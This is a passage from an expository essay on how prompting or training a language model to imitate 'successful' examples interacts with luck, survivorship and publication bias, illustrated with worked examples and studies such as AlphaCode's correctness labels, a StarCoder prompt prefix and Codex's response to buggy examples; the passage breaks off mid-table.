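Competition between firms can have the same effect. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which firms draw their performance from bell curves with different averages and spreads. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the widest spread, whatever its average. For example, a steady firm with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 is as likely to score above 2 as an erratic firm with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, but the erratic firm is about 200 times as likely to score above 5.

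### When the top performers are not the most skilled

An extreme result can be a poor sign of skill even if nobody chose a risky strategy. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) models players over 50 rounds in which each success raises the chance of the next. The strength of this effect varies, and an observer who sees only the final score doesn't know how strong it was. A nearly perfect score therefore mainly indicates that early luck led to further successes. Players just below the top have higher expected skill than the top scorers because their scores are less likely to result from amplified early luck.

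In a simplified version, suppose half the players are strong and win a round 60% of the time, while the others are weak and win 40% of the time. In half the games the rounds are independent, and in the rest the result of the first round repeats until the end. A player who wins all 50 rounds was almost certainly in a repeating game, so the score is no stronger evidence than a single win, and the chance that the player is strong is 60%. A player with 35 wins must have been in a game with independent rounds, and is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, times as likely to be strong as weak.

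Liu and Tsay explain that the effect depends on skill varying less than the degree to which success leads to more success. They illustrate this with 8,297 acts on the Billboard 100, the main American singles chart, from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that reached places 22 to 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Chart position measures popularity, not talent, so the figures support the claim about repeating a success more directly than the claim about skill.

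In *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu later accepted that their argument doesn't apply to industries where everyone already knows that success leads to more success. In that case, no one learns anything new from an extreme result about how strong the effect was. They offer a second model, in which customers care about both a product's quality and its popularity, and average quality dips in the middle of the range of market shares. A product with a middling share probably had an early lead but gained little from it, which suggests low quality. The products with the highest shares are again the best on average. Denrell and Liu found this pattern in action and adventure films, whose average ratings rise with sales, then fall, then rise again. They didn't find it in dramas, where the advantages of a wide release are weaker.

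Whether imitation helps also depends on how luck is distributed. If luck follows the same bell curve for everyone, a higher score always means higher expected skill, and imitating the top performer is the best available guess. This can fail when extreme luck is more common than a bell curve predicts. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show that if such luck also persists over time, stricter selection first raises the average skill of the survivors and then lowers it. In their model, no one has a reason to gamble, since skill is unrelated to risk-taking. Similarly, Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that someone who correctly foresaw an enormous hit may well be a worse forecaster than others.

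These studies concern people, firms and products, not language models. If writers describe people in training text much as the studies' models assume, prompting with "the most successful investor in history" would be a worse choice than describing someone with a long and consistently good record. But Liu and Tsay also point out that copying the most successful people can be sensible, because in many settings they are better as well as luckier. The level of success a prompt should describe depends on how much of the variation at the top comes from luck, which the person writing the prompt will seldom know.

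### Favourable circumstances

Successful attempts also differ from ordinary ones in their circumstances. Suppose half of all new restaurants happen to get a good location and 90% of those succeed, while the other half get a poor location and 10% of those succeed. Overall, half of the restaurants succeed, and 90% of the successful ones had a good location. Someone who imitates successful owners will still get a poor location half the time.

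Russo distinguishes the situations in successful records from those the imitator will face. Each situation appears in the successful records in proportion to how often it arose multiplied by the chance of success from there. This does no harm if the imitator learns perfectly, because the success-conditioned policy is defined separately for good and poor locations and improves on the recorded owners in each. But an imitator that learns imperfectly may handle poor locations badly, because only a tenth of the successful examples come from them and mistakes there barely affect the training score, even though the imitator will face poor locations half the time.

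Russo's bound on the damage is

$$\left|\,\rho(\hat{\pi}) - \rho(\pi_+)\,\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{M \Delta}{2}}.$$

The left side is the gap in success rate between the learned policy, $\hat{\pi}$, and the exact success-conditioned policy, $\pi_+$. On the right, $\Delta$ is the extra prediction error summed over a whole attempt, and $M$ is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the imitator meets a situation to how often it appears in the successful records. (Russo's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses it as defined here.) For the restaurants, $M$ is 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5. If the extra error is 0.02, the learned policy's success rate is guaranteed to be within 22 percentage points of the exact policy's. If $M$ were 1, it would be guaranteed to be within 10 points.

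When a model writes text without outside interruption, the process is deterministic apart from the model's own choices, and $M$ is exactly 1. A model that chooses tokens as successful texts did will produce successful texts in the same proportions as the record. If success depends only on the text, as when a program is run against a fixed set of tests, exact conditioning would succeed every time. For long texts, the bound still requires a very small error per token, because $\Delta$ is the total over all tokens. A total error of 0.02 over a thousand tokens allows an average of only 0.00002 per token.

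Chance returns when something outside the model contributes to the text, such as an opponent's move or the day's share prices, or when a person carries out a plan the model has written. A model asked for the story of a successful restaurant can consistently include a good location, but the story doesn't provide that location to a reader who opens the restaurant. Describing the actual site in the prompt removes this particular problem, because the model no longer has to infer the circumstances from the success.

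### What the theorem assumes and what a prompt may break

The theorem assumes exact conditioning on a true label, in situations where success is possible. Russo mainly applies it to training methods in which a program checks each attempt and the model trains on the successes. Prompting includes no such check, and any of the assumptions may fail.

Exact conditioning would require the model to know how actions and outcomes are related in the user's particular situation. A model may have seen thousands of texts described as successful but none about a situation like the user's. It may then pick up what those texts have in common, such as a confident tone, without any of the decisions that made them succeed. Russo proposes using the size of the change in a policy as a measure of improvement, because under exact conditioning it equals the improvement relative to the original chance of success.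 The measure can be computed from the two policies' probabilities at situations from successful attempts, without making new attempts. It would be a poor guide for prompts, since adding the word "award-winning" might change almost every sentence of a plan without changing its chance of success.

The label may also be false. If false claims are equally common for every action, they only weaken the prompt, by an amount the proxy formula gives. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and writers claim success after 60% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Conditioning on the claim then keeps a third of the gain from conditioning on real success. The guarantee no longer holds if false claims are more common for some actions than others, as when a program passes because its tests are too weak to catch its bugs.

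The definition of the success-conditioned policy divides by the chance of success, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. A user can easily write a prompt that breaks this rule, for example by introducing a correct proof of a false statement. No such proof exists, so the closest matches in the training text are mistaken proofs whose writers believed them, and the most likely continuation is another mistaken proof.

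## Texts that report wins more often than losses

An invented example shows when a shortage of failures in the training text harms a user who asks for a successful plan. In it, people try two strategies equally often. The steady strategy succeeds 60% of the time and the gamble 20%, so 40% of all attempts succeed.

### Missing losses

Suppose people make 100 attempts with each strategy, then write up half of their successes and 5% of their failures. The record contains 30 successes and 2 failures with the steady strategy, and 10 successes and 4 failures with the gamble. Anyone who counts these outcomes will conclude that the steady strategy works 94% of the time and the gamble 71%. The true rates are 60% and 20%, so the gamble looks about three quarters as reliable as the steady strategy when it is a third as reliable.

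A model that conditions on success still chooses strategies as it would with a complete record. The steady strategy accounts for 30 of the 40 recorded successes and would account for 60 of 80 in a complete record, which is 75% in both cases. A model that chooses strategies in these proportions succeeds 50% of the time.

Bayes' rule needs only one more factor to cover this case. As before, $\pi_0(a)$ is how often people take action $a$ and $Q(a)$ is the chance of success after it. Let $r(a)$ be the share of those successes that someone writes up. Then

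$$P(a \mid \text{recorded success}) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)\,r(a)}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,Q(b)\,r(b)}.$$

The formula includes the reporting rate for successes but not the rate for failures, and the rate for successes cancels if it is the same for every action.

Missing losses do change what the model produces when the prompt contains no claim of success. Of the 46 texts in the record, 32 describe the steady strategy, so a model that imitates the record chooses that strategy about 70% of the time and succeeds 48% of the time. Adding the claim raises the success rate by only two percentage points, compared with ten if people had written up every attempt, because most of the selection already happened when people chose what to write up.

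### Larger wins with more coverage

The result changes if writers report some kinds of success more often than others. Suppose the gamble's wins are larger and make better stories, so people write up 50% of them but only 5% of the steady strategy's wins. The record then contains 10 successes from the gamble and 3 from the steady strategy. A model conditioned on success chooses the gamble 77% of the time and succeeds 29% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

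| What people write up | Steady to gamble, no claim | Success rate | Steady to gamble, with claim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50 to 50 | 40% | 75 to 25 | 50% |
| 50% of wins, 5% of losses | 70 to 30 | 48% | 75 to 25 | 50% |
| 5% of steady wins, 50% of gamble wins, 5% of losses | 26 to 74 | 31% | 23 to 77 | 29% |

Russo's guarantee doesn't cover this case because the model conditions on a recorded win, which is only a proxy for a win. An attempt becomes a recorded win 3% of the time with the steady strategy and 10% of the time with the gamble, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. Leaving the claim out of the prompt would help little, since the user would still get the gamble about 74% of the time.

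In this example, the steady strategy wins three times as often as the gamble, so the claim does harm once the gamble's wins are more than three times as likely to be recorded as the steady strategy's. With more actions, imitating recorded wins lowers the success rate whenever $Q(a)$ and $Q(a)\,r(a)$ have a negative covariance, weighting each action by its popularity. The factor $r(a)$ can exceed 1 if it stands for the average number of texts about each win, since a famous bet can appear in thousands of articles, though a sensible one may appear in none.

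Coverage that grows with the size of a win can favour the better strategy. If a win with the gamble is worth five times as much as a steady win, and failures lose nothing, the gamble has the higher average value and deserves the extra coverage. If it is worth only twice as much, the gamble averages 0.4 against 0.6 for the steady strategy, and imitating the recorded wins lowers the average value from 0.50 to about 0.45. Coverage is misleading when it rises faster than value, or when the gamble's failures cause large losses.

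### False claims of success

Some of the recorded successes may be failures that their writers presented as successes. If $f(a)$ is the share of an action's failures that this happens to, the weight on the action becomes

$$\pi_0(a)\left[\,Q(a)\,r(a) + \left(1 - Q(a)\right) f(a)\,\right].$$

In the earlier case, people write up half of all successes and 5% of failures. If they describe every failure they write up as a success, all 46 texts contain a claim of success, so conditioning on that claim has no effect and the choice stays at 70 to 30.

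False claims do more damage when they are concentrated on one strategy. Suppose writers never misreport the steady strategy but present a quarter of the gamble's failures as successes. The record then shows 10 real and 20 false successes for the gamble, against 30 real ones for the steady strategy. Prompting with a claim of success would then select each strategy half the time, which is no better than choosing at random, and any higher rate of false claims would make it worse than random. This can happen without anyone lying, because an investor may report a success while a risky position is ahead and later lose money on it.

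### When the missing losses do matter

Paster and colleagues' repair for return conditioning replaces each result with the average return of its cluster, which works only if the record includes enough of the losses. In their gambling task, the repair led to the safe action. But suppose people had recorded only half of the plays that made money and 5% of the plays that lost. The large gamble, whose true average is −5, would have a recorded average of about 3.2, compared with about 0.4 for the small gamble and 1 for the safe action. A request for the highest average would then produce the large gamble.

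The same problem affects any trait label based on an incomplete record. An investor's reputation, for example, may not reflect their losses, unlike a chess rating, which is calculated from both wins and losses.

Investment funds show how this can happen without any writer choosing what to report. In a simple example, cautious funds gain or lose 2% with equal chances and bold funds gain or lose 20%, so both kinds average zero. If every fund that loses more than 10% closes and disappears from the data, the surviving bold funds show an average gain of 20%, while the cautious funds still show zero. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues argued in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992) that removing failed funds can make past returns appear to predict future ones when they do not, because volatile funds that survive one period tend to have high returns among the next period's survivors too.

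Denrell made a similar argument about business writing in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). If managers learn mainly from firms that survived, a risky practice can look beneficial even if it does not improve average performance, because the firms it ruined are no longer there to study.

### How selective real records are

The clearest measurements come from science, where researchers can sometimes find out what went unpublished. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 152 randomly chosen psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a type of article that journals review and accept before anyone knows the results. The evidence supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

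Selective publication alone probably can't explain a gap this large. If 44% were the true rate, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely to appear as negative ones to make up 96% of the literature. Direct measurements suggest smaller ratios. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two thirds of their null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that strong results in the same study were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up. Together, these figures imply that strong results were roughly three times as likely as null results to be written up, although journals may then select further.

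Part of the remaining gap may come from the choice of hypotheses, since researchers choose when to use a Registered Report and may do so for riskier ideas. Scheel and colleagues also name inflated false-positive rates as a plausible factor. Researchers who try several analyses and report the one that worked turn a negative result into a positive one, which raises $f$ as well as $r$.

*Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. If half of all trials were positive, about two thirds of the published ones would be. A reader of the published trials would overestimate how often the drugs work, but if the two publication rates did not vary by drug, each drug's share of the published successes would still match its share of all successes.

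Repeating published experiments is another way to measure the distortion. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* describes a large project in which 97% of the original studies had reported positive findings, but only 36% of those findings held up when repeated. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that survive testing. His estimates, which he describes as order-of-magnitude, are 0.56 for psychology, 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. A replication can fail even when the original finding is true, so the gap does not directly measure how many claims are false.

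Machine learning research shows a similar bias. Lee describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparison with a weak baseline. These claims all favour machine learning, so they are closer to the harmful case, in which false successes cluster around one strategy, than to the case in which failures are missing evenly across strategies.

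Selection by statistical significance also favours large effects. Suppose the true effect of a treatment is 0.2 and a small study estimates it with a standard error of 0.2. The estimate is significantly positive only if it exceeds about 0.39, so every significant positive result from such studies will be nearly double the true effect or more. Other researchers also cite positive results more often, as *Preregistration in practice* notes in its review of earlier work, and each citation repeats the claim in another text.

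These measurements mostly compare positive results with negative ones. The effect of a success prompt depends instead on whether wins from risky methods get more coverage than wins from steady ones. Evidence that journals leave out null results does not answer that question, and the answer could easily differ between medicine and stories about investors.

### Survivorship in language models' judgments

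*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) argues that if pretraining text mostly describes large firms that survived, a model will learn associations close to those of a world where only the survivors had existed. It cites findings that models tend to favour shares in large companies when the evidence conflicts. These findings fit the argument, but models might favour large companies simply because people write about them more.

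Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues ran a more direct test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which covered 20 language models and 30 biases, with 1,000 management decisions for each bias. The questions on survivorship bias described a pool of good and bad candidates, such as suppliers, and a characteristic shared by 90% to 95% of the good ones. One version of each question also stated that a nearly identical share of the bad ones had the characteristic, and the other left this out. The model rated from 1 to 7 how important the characteristic was for telling good candidates from bad.

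The bias score is the rating without the failures minus the rating with them, divided by the larger of the two. It averaged 0.41 across the models, among the highest averages of the 30 biases. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.82 and GPT-4o 0.79, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about zero.

A high score can reflect sound reasoning. A careful judge who sees both figures would rate the characteristic 1, because it doesn't distinguish the groups. Without the second figure, the same judge might choose the midpoint, 4, to express uncertainty, and would score $(4-1)/4 = 0.75$. A judge who ignored the failures and rated the characteristic 6 both times would score zero. This difference may be why the larger Llama models scored higher than the smaller ones, with Llama 3.2 1B at 0.12 and Llama 3.1 8B at 0.39. Many models rate a characteristic lower once they see the failures, but the score alone can't separate sensible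 uncertainty from survivorship bias. The test also measures how models handle figures in the prompt, not what they absorbed from training text, and all the models tested are now two years old.

### Predictions of experimental results

Lee argues that models trained on a mostly positive literature will overestimate how often experiments succeed, but he presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment of his own. He proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing their predicted chances of success with the outcomes. He expects the models to overestimate the chances of success for trials that failed. The test would be fair only if the models had not seen the results in training.

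Studies that use models in place of human participants provide some evidence. The researchers prompt a model to answer as many different people would, show some of these simulated people a treatment, and compare their answers with those of the rest. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and, according to *The AI interviewer*, recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that the simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, and sometimes significant where the original study had found no significant effect.

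Preregistered experiments are a better test because a collection of them contains more of the disappointing results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 preregistered American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. Predictions can correlate highly with real effects even if every prediction is too large. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, report that in earlier comparisons, models often got the order and direction of effects right but inflated their size. A user choosing between two treatments might still choose correctly, much as a reader of the selective record above would still rank the steady strategy first.

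Inflated effects may come from publication bias, but a simpler possible cause is that simulated people vary too little in their answers. Psychologists often standardise an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of people's answers. If treatment moves the average by 2 points and the standard deviation is 10, the standardised effect is 0.2. If simulated people vary only half as much, the same 2 points give an effect of 0.4. Li and Ji note that simulations can compress the variation between individuals. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, similarly found that too little variety in the sampled answers biased their estimates of effect size.

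Saynova and colleagues also tested whether simulated answers could separate findings that replicate from those that don't. They used 14 studies, 9 of which had replicated. The best model, Mistral 7B, had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that were right with the share of the actual positives it found. If "positive" means a successful replication, a program that predicted success every time would score 78%. With so few studies, the result gives little reason to think that models correct for publication bias.

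Li and Ji measured effects in percentage points, so a compressed spread can't directly account for the errors they found. They used three small models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on messages about climate change. The models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4.4 for two standard regression methods, which had the advantage of training on human responses. The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, so simulating people's opinions realistically did not mean they could reliably predict what would change those opinions.

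The models' errors about behaviour did not always lean towards success, and in at least one case they underestimated how much a message changed what people did. They also linked beliefs and actions too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 in the human data and 0.39 for simulated participants in the model Li and Ji examined. This difference matters for plans because a plan that persuades people often fails to change what they do.

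*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models and a group of human experts could predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right between 14% and 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes were predictable. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered hard to predict to about 80% on those they considered easy, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they judged an outcome to be. A model with this weakness would have trouble judging how much of a reported success came from chance. However, the accuracy scores do not distinguish predictions that were too optimistic from those that were too pessimistic.

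The strongest evidence against a general bias towards success comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models hypotheses such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in this type of cell", together with up to 16 results from related experiments. Half of the hypotheses were true by the researchers' criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, but the probabilities they gave were systematically too low. Their Brier scores, which average the squared error of each probability, were no better than the score for answering 50% every time.

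If a literature of mostly positive results had simply taught these models that most hypotheses are true, their probabilities should have been too high. But Igoe and colleagues created the even split by balancing uneven datasets, and if most drugs leave most genes unchanged, a low estimate would be reasonable outside the test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse. The models also changed their probabilities more than individual results justified. This is a different fault from starting with too high an expectation of success, but it could still allow a prompt that reports one impressive win to raise their estimates too far.

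### Training on recorded failures

Lee proposes publishing more failures and training models on them. He separates failures of method, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases in which nobody can tell which of these happened, because a badly run experiment provides little evidence about whether the idea was wrong. One of his proposed experiments would add related successes, related failures or both to a prompt that asks a model about a clinical trial. He expects successes alone to make the model's predictions worse.

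The evidence he cites for training on failures comes from narrower tasks. In his account, Toniato and colleagues (2025) added failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data and improved its predictions of reaction outcomes. BaNEL, a 2025 method, used only failed attempts to raise a generative model's success rate by orders of magnitude on tasks where success was very rare.

It may seem odd that failures alone could teach a model to succeed. But an attempt either succeeds or fails, so

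$$P(a)\,P(\text{success} \mid a) = P(a) - P(a)\,P(\text{failure} \mid a).$$

In the invented example, each strategy accounts for 50% of all attempts. Failures with the steady strategy make up 20% of all attempts and failures with the gamble 40%. Subtracting these leaves successes at 30% and 10%, the same 75 to 25 split that counting successes directly would give. This only works if the model has data on how often people try each strategy and what share of the failures were recorded. A few failures published because they make good stories would not be enough.

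Adding failures to the training text would therefore mainly improve estimates of how likely a plan is to work. It would not change the proportions among the recorded successes, so winning gambles would remain overrepresented there. The added failures might also help a model that learns imperfectly, because comparing failed and successful attempts can show which decisions mattered and which were common to both.

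Igoe and colleagues at Edison Scientific trained an open model on 96,000 hypotheses, half of them unsupported, and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. When they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Half of the hypotheses in each area were true, so the model may have stayed calibrated mostly because it had learned that proportion.

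## Code prompts that assert a correct solution

Programming contests keep a record of failed attempts, unlike scientific journals, which leave out many failures. Entrants submit programs to a website that runs each one on a set of tests, and both the passing and the failing programs stay available. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, used this record to train AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving contest problems. AlphaCode finished slightly below the middle of the field, on average, in ten simulated contests. Later systems do far better, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but its training data labelled programs as successes or failures, which makes it a close match in programming to return conditioning.

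### Correct and incorrect submissions

The training set covered 13,328 problems, with an average of about 920 submissions each. Only about 36% of the submissions were correct. The researchers added the line CORRECT SOLUTION or INCORRECT SOLUTION above each problem description, based on tests of the program rather than its author's opinion of it. When they later asked the model for new programs, they always used CORRECT SOLUTION. This is return conditioning with two possible returns.

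While cleaning the data, the researchers removed Python and C++ programs that passed no tests, and then those that passed fewer than 10% of the remaining tests, so the failures they kept had usually got part of the problem right. As with the missing losses in the invented example, removing failures doesn't change which programs are labeled as successes.

Fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's programs passed even the few example tests printed in the problem statement. Exact conditioning on the CORRECT SOLUTION label should in theory have succeeded every time, because success depended only on the text. But it would require the model to identify which programs solve a new problem, which is the whole difficulty of the contest, so the label can only elicit abilities the model already has.

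Li, Choi and colleagues measured the gain by generating up to a million programs per problem, discarding those that failed the example tests, and submitting at most ten of the rest. A problem counted as solved if any submission passed the hidden tests. They added their improvements one at a time to a model with about a billion parameters. The table shows the share of problems solved before and after what they called the value step, which introduced the correctness labels.

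| Programs drawn per problem | Before the value step | After the value step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

With 1,000 programs, the improvement is clear, since the 95% confidence interval was 6.4% to 7.0% before the step and 9.8% to 11.1% after it. With 100,000 or a million, the intervals overlap. On the validation set of 117 problems, the gain shrank from about four extra problems to about one as the number of programs grew.

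In the same step that changed the labels, the researchers also gave the model an auxiliary task, in which a small added network had to predict from the model's internal representations whether a program was correct. They didn't use these predictions when sampling programs, but learning to tell correct programs from incorrect ones could still have improved the model. The figures in the table don't separate the effect of this task from that of the labels.

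Changing the label at sampling time is a cleaner test, because the trained model stays the same. When the line read INCORRECT SOLUTION, the model solved fewer problems with ten submissions, but the share of problems with at least one correct program among all its samples did not fall. Li, Choi and colleagues suggest that the model may have written more programs that passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones. Wrong programs would then have taken up more of the ten submissions. This is plausible if the failures in the training data were mostly near misses.

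Leaving the line out lowered both measures, but not significantly. That result is hard to apply to ordinary prompts, because the model had trained on problems with one label or the other, and a problem with neither was unusual for it. Still, if the label accounted for most of the gain in the table, removing it would probably have lowered the measures more. The auxiliary task may account for much of the gain.

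The shrinking gain also suggests that the value step made correct programs more common without making many new problems solvable. AlphaCode's solve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs drawn. By that trend, a user with enough computing time could have roughly matched the step's gain at 1,000 programs by drawing about three and a half times as many without it, and its gain at 100,000 programs by drawing about twice as many.

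A label that named a method had a more visible effect on strategy. The problems also had tags such as "greedy" or "number theory", which describe the kind of algorithm that might help. For one problem about prime numbers, the tag "brute force" led to a program that searched for an answer in a loop, while "number theory" led to one that printed the answer directly. Over 2,048 samples, the model solved the problem 29 times with the "number theory" tag and 9 times with "brute force". Across the validation problems as a whole, however, supplying the true tags did no better than drawing new random tags for each program, which the researchers attributed to the variety that random tags provide. A user who has good reason to favour one method can still name it instead of relying on a claim of success to elicit it.

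### A comment that promises a correct answer

Most code on the internet has no label based on testing, so an ordinary prompt has to rely on what programmers wrote about their own work. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) tried such a prompt on the model of the same name, an open model from the BigCode research collaboration. They used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, each with a description, an unfinished function and some tests. At the top of each problem, they added a file name, "solutions/solution_1.py", and the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". StarCoder's success rate on a single attempt rose from 33.6% to 40.8%.

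The same prompt made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, the model that the researchers trained further on Python to make StarCoder. They also tried the comment, without the file name, on CodeGen-16B-Mono, a Salesforce model of similar size. Its score fell to 28.1%, compared with 29.3% in their main results. That drop amounts to about two problems, so it is weak evidence that the comment did harm, but it gives no support to the idea that claiming success helps in general. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues describe such prefixes as typically specific to one model.

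StarCoder's gain is also hard to attribute to the claim alone. The runs with the prompt used a sampling temperature of 0.1, while the runs without it used 0.2, and a lower temperature makes the model keep more closely to its most probable continuations. The file name may have helped too, since a folder called "solutions" is a clue about where the code came from. The researchers also tried a few prefixes on the benchmark before choosing this one, so some of the 7.2 points may be due to chance.

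They tried the prompt because they found that several of StarCoder's programs were effectively empty. The function contained only "pass", the Python keyword for doing nothing, or a comment such as "Insert code here". Every model they evaluated sometimes did this. The models probably learned it from training text that included programming course exercises with the answers left blank, which look very much like HumanEval problems.

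A comment that announces the correct implementation makes a blank exercise an unlikely continuation, and this alone could raise the score. Suppose a share $e$ of the attempts are empty and the rest succeed at a rate $q$. The overall score is then

$$(1 - e)\,q.$$

If $q$ is 40.8% with or without the comment, and about 18% of attempts without it are empty, the score without it would be 33.6%. In that case, the comment would have replaced empty attempts with real ones of the same average quality as the rest, without improving the programs StarCoder was already writing.

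The StarCoder paper doesn't report how many programs were empty, so how much of the gain this explains is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) created HumanEval to test Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, prints 64 randomly drawn Codex attempts at eight of the problems, and three of them, just under 5%, do nothing. If StarCoder produced empty programs at the same rate, replacing them with real attempts would raise its score only to about 35%. But Codex was a different model, running at a much higher temperature, and 64 attempts are too few to settle the question.

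Fewer blank answers help the user whatever the cause. But the higher score is not evidence that the claim led the model to better algorithms, and a model that seldom leaves the answer blank is unlikely to gain as much.

### Bugs as evidence about the author

Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested how Codex responds to evidence that the author of the code in its prompt makes mistakes. For 30 of the HumanEval problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a single-character mistake or a loop that runs one time too few. They then gave Codex prompts with three solved problems before the one it had to solve. The three solutions were all correct in some prompts and all buggy in others.

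Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped a little, but most of the gap remained.

Bayes' rule suggests why a comment asserting correctness has so little effect after three buggy programs. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and half are careless, and careless ones are four times as likely to make a bug of this kind. After three bugs, the odds that the author is careless are $4^3$, or 64, to 1. If careful programmers are twice as likely to write a comment about correctness, adding one reduces the odds to 32 to 1, and the best prediction is still another buggy program. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, since anyone can type the word "correct" and a careless programmer may not know that it's false.

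Example code in a prompt is closer to a trait label than to an outcome label, since a bug in each of three programs is evidence of how the programmer usually works. Codex also performed better with three correct examples than with none, so a user who wants good code from a base model may do better to show it good code than to assert that good code follows.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues considered another explanation, that the buggy prompts confused the model because they were unusual. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied the training data, contains plenty of code with similar mistakes. The growing gap also fits the view that larger models are better at detecting signs of a careless author. However, the instruction in the prompt is more an order than a claim of success, and Codex was not trained to follow orders. A chat model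 might respond quite differently.

Programmers sometimes admit failure in writing, which makes their comments less one-sided than scientific abstracts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues also trained a version of Codex to describe a function from its code. One description it produced was "This test is not correctly written and it's not my solution".

### Quality labels and GitHub stars

To reduce buggy output, the Codex paper proposes labelling the training data by code quality, then prompting the model with the high-quality label. AlphaCode's correctness labels are a version of this idea for contest problems. Another option is to train only on good code. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and 37.7% after further training on correctly implemented, self-contained functions. Those functions also resembled HumanEval problems more closely than ordinary GitHub files do, so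 correctness may not account for the whole gain.

Labels of this kind require someone to test the code, and most files on GitHub come without suitable tests. Popularity is a substitute that is easier to obtain, because GitHub users can star any project they like. The developers of two open code models, SantaCoder in 2023 and OpenCoder in 2024, tried keeping only files from projects with at least five stars. Both groups found that models trained on these files did worse than models trained without the filter.

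Stars are a poor guide to the quality of a file. People give them to a whole project, usually because it is useful or well known, and a badly written tool that many people need can collect thousands. In Russo's proxy formula, stars may have low alignment with correctness. But filtering by stars also leaves fewer files to learn from, and OpenCoder's developers blamed their result on a loss of variety in the data. Their explanation would apply even if popular code were better on average. Neither experiment tested a prompt, though a prompt that describes the code as coming from a famous project relies on the same link between popularity and quality.

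### How a wrong program passes

A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still pass its tests by luck, because the result depends on which tests were chosen. For example, a program that fails only on negative numbers will earn the label "passes all tests" if nobody thought to include a negative number.

A simple model shows how quickly this chance falls. If a bug affects a share $b$ of all possible inputs, and someone picks $n$ test inputs independently at random, the faulty program passes with probability

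$$(1 - b)^n.$$

If tests are independent, a bug that affects 10% of inputs has a 43% chance of going undetected by 8 tests and practically no chance of going undetected by 200. A bug that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected 92% of the time with 8 tests and 13% of the time with 200. HumanEval has about 8 tests per problem. Real tests are rarely independent, though, and Li, Choi and colleagues warn that a large number of tests may all cover similar cases.

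They checked how often this happens by reading programs themselves. For each dataset, they randomly chose 50 problems that their billion-parameter model had apparently solved and examined one passing program for each. In the table below, APPS is an earlier collection of programming problems, and CodeContests is the dataset they built for AlphaCode.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs drawn per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
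|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% |
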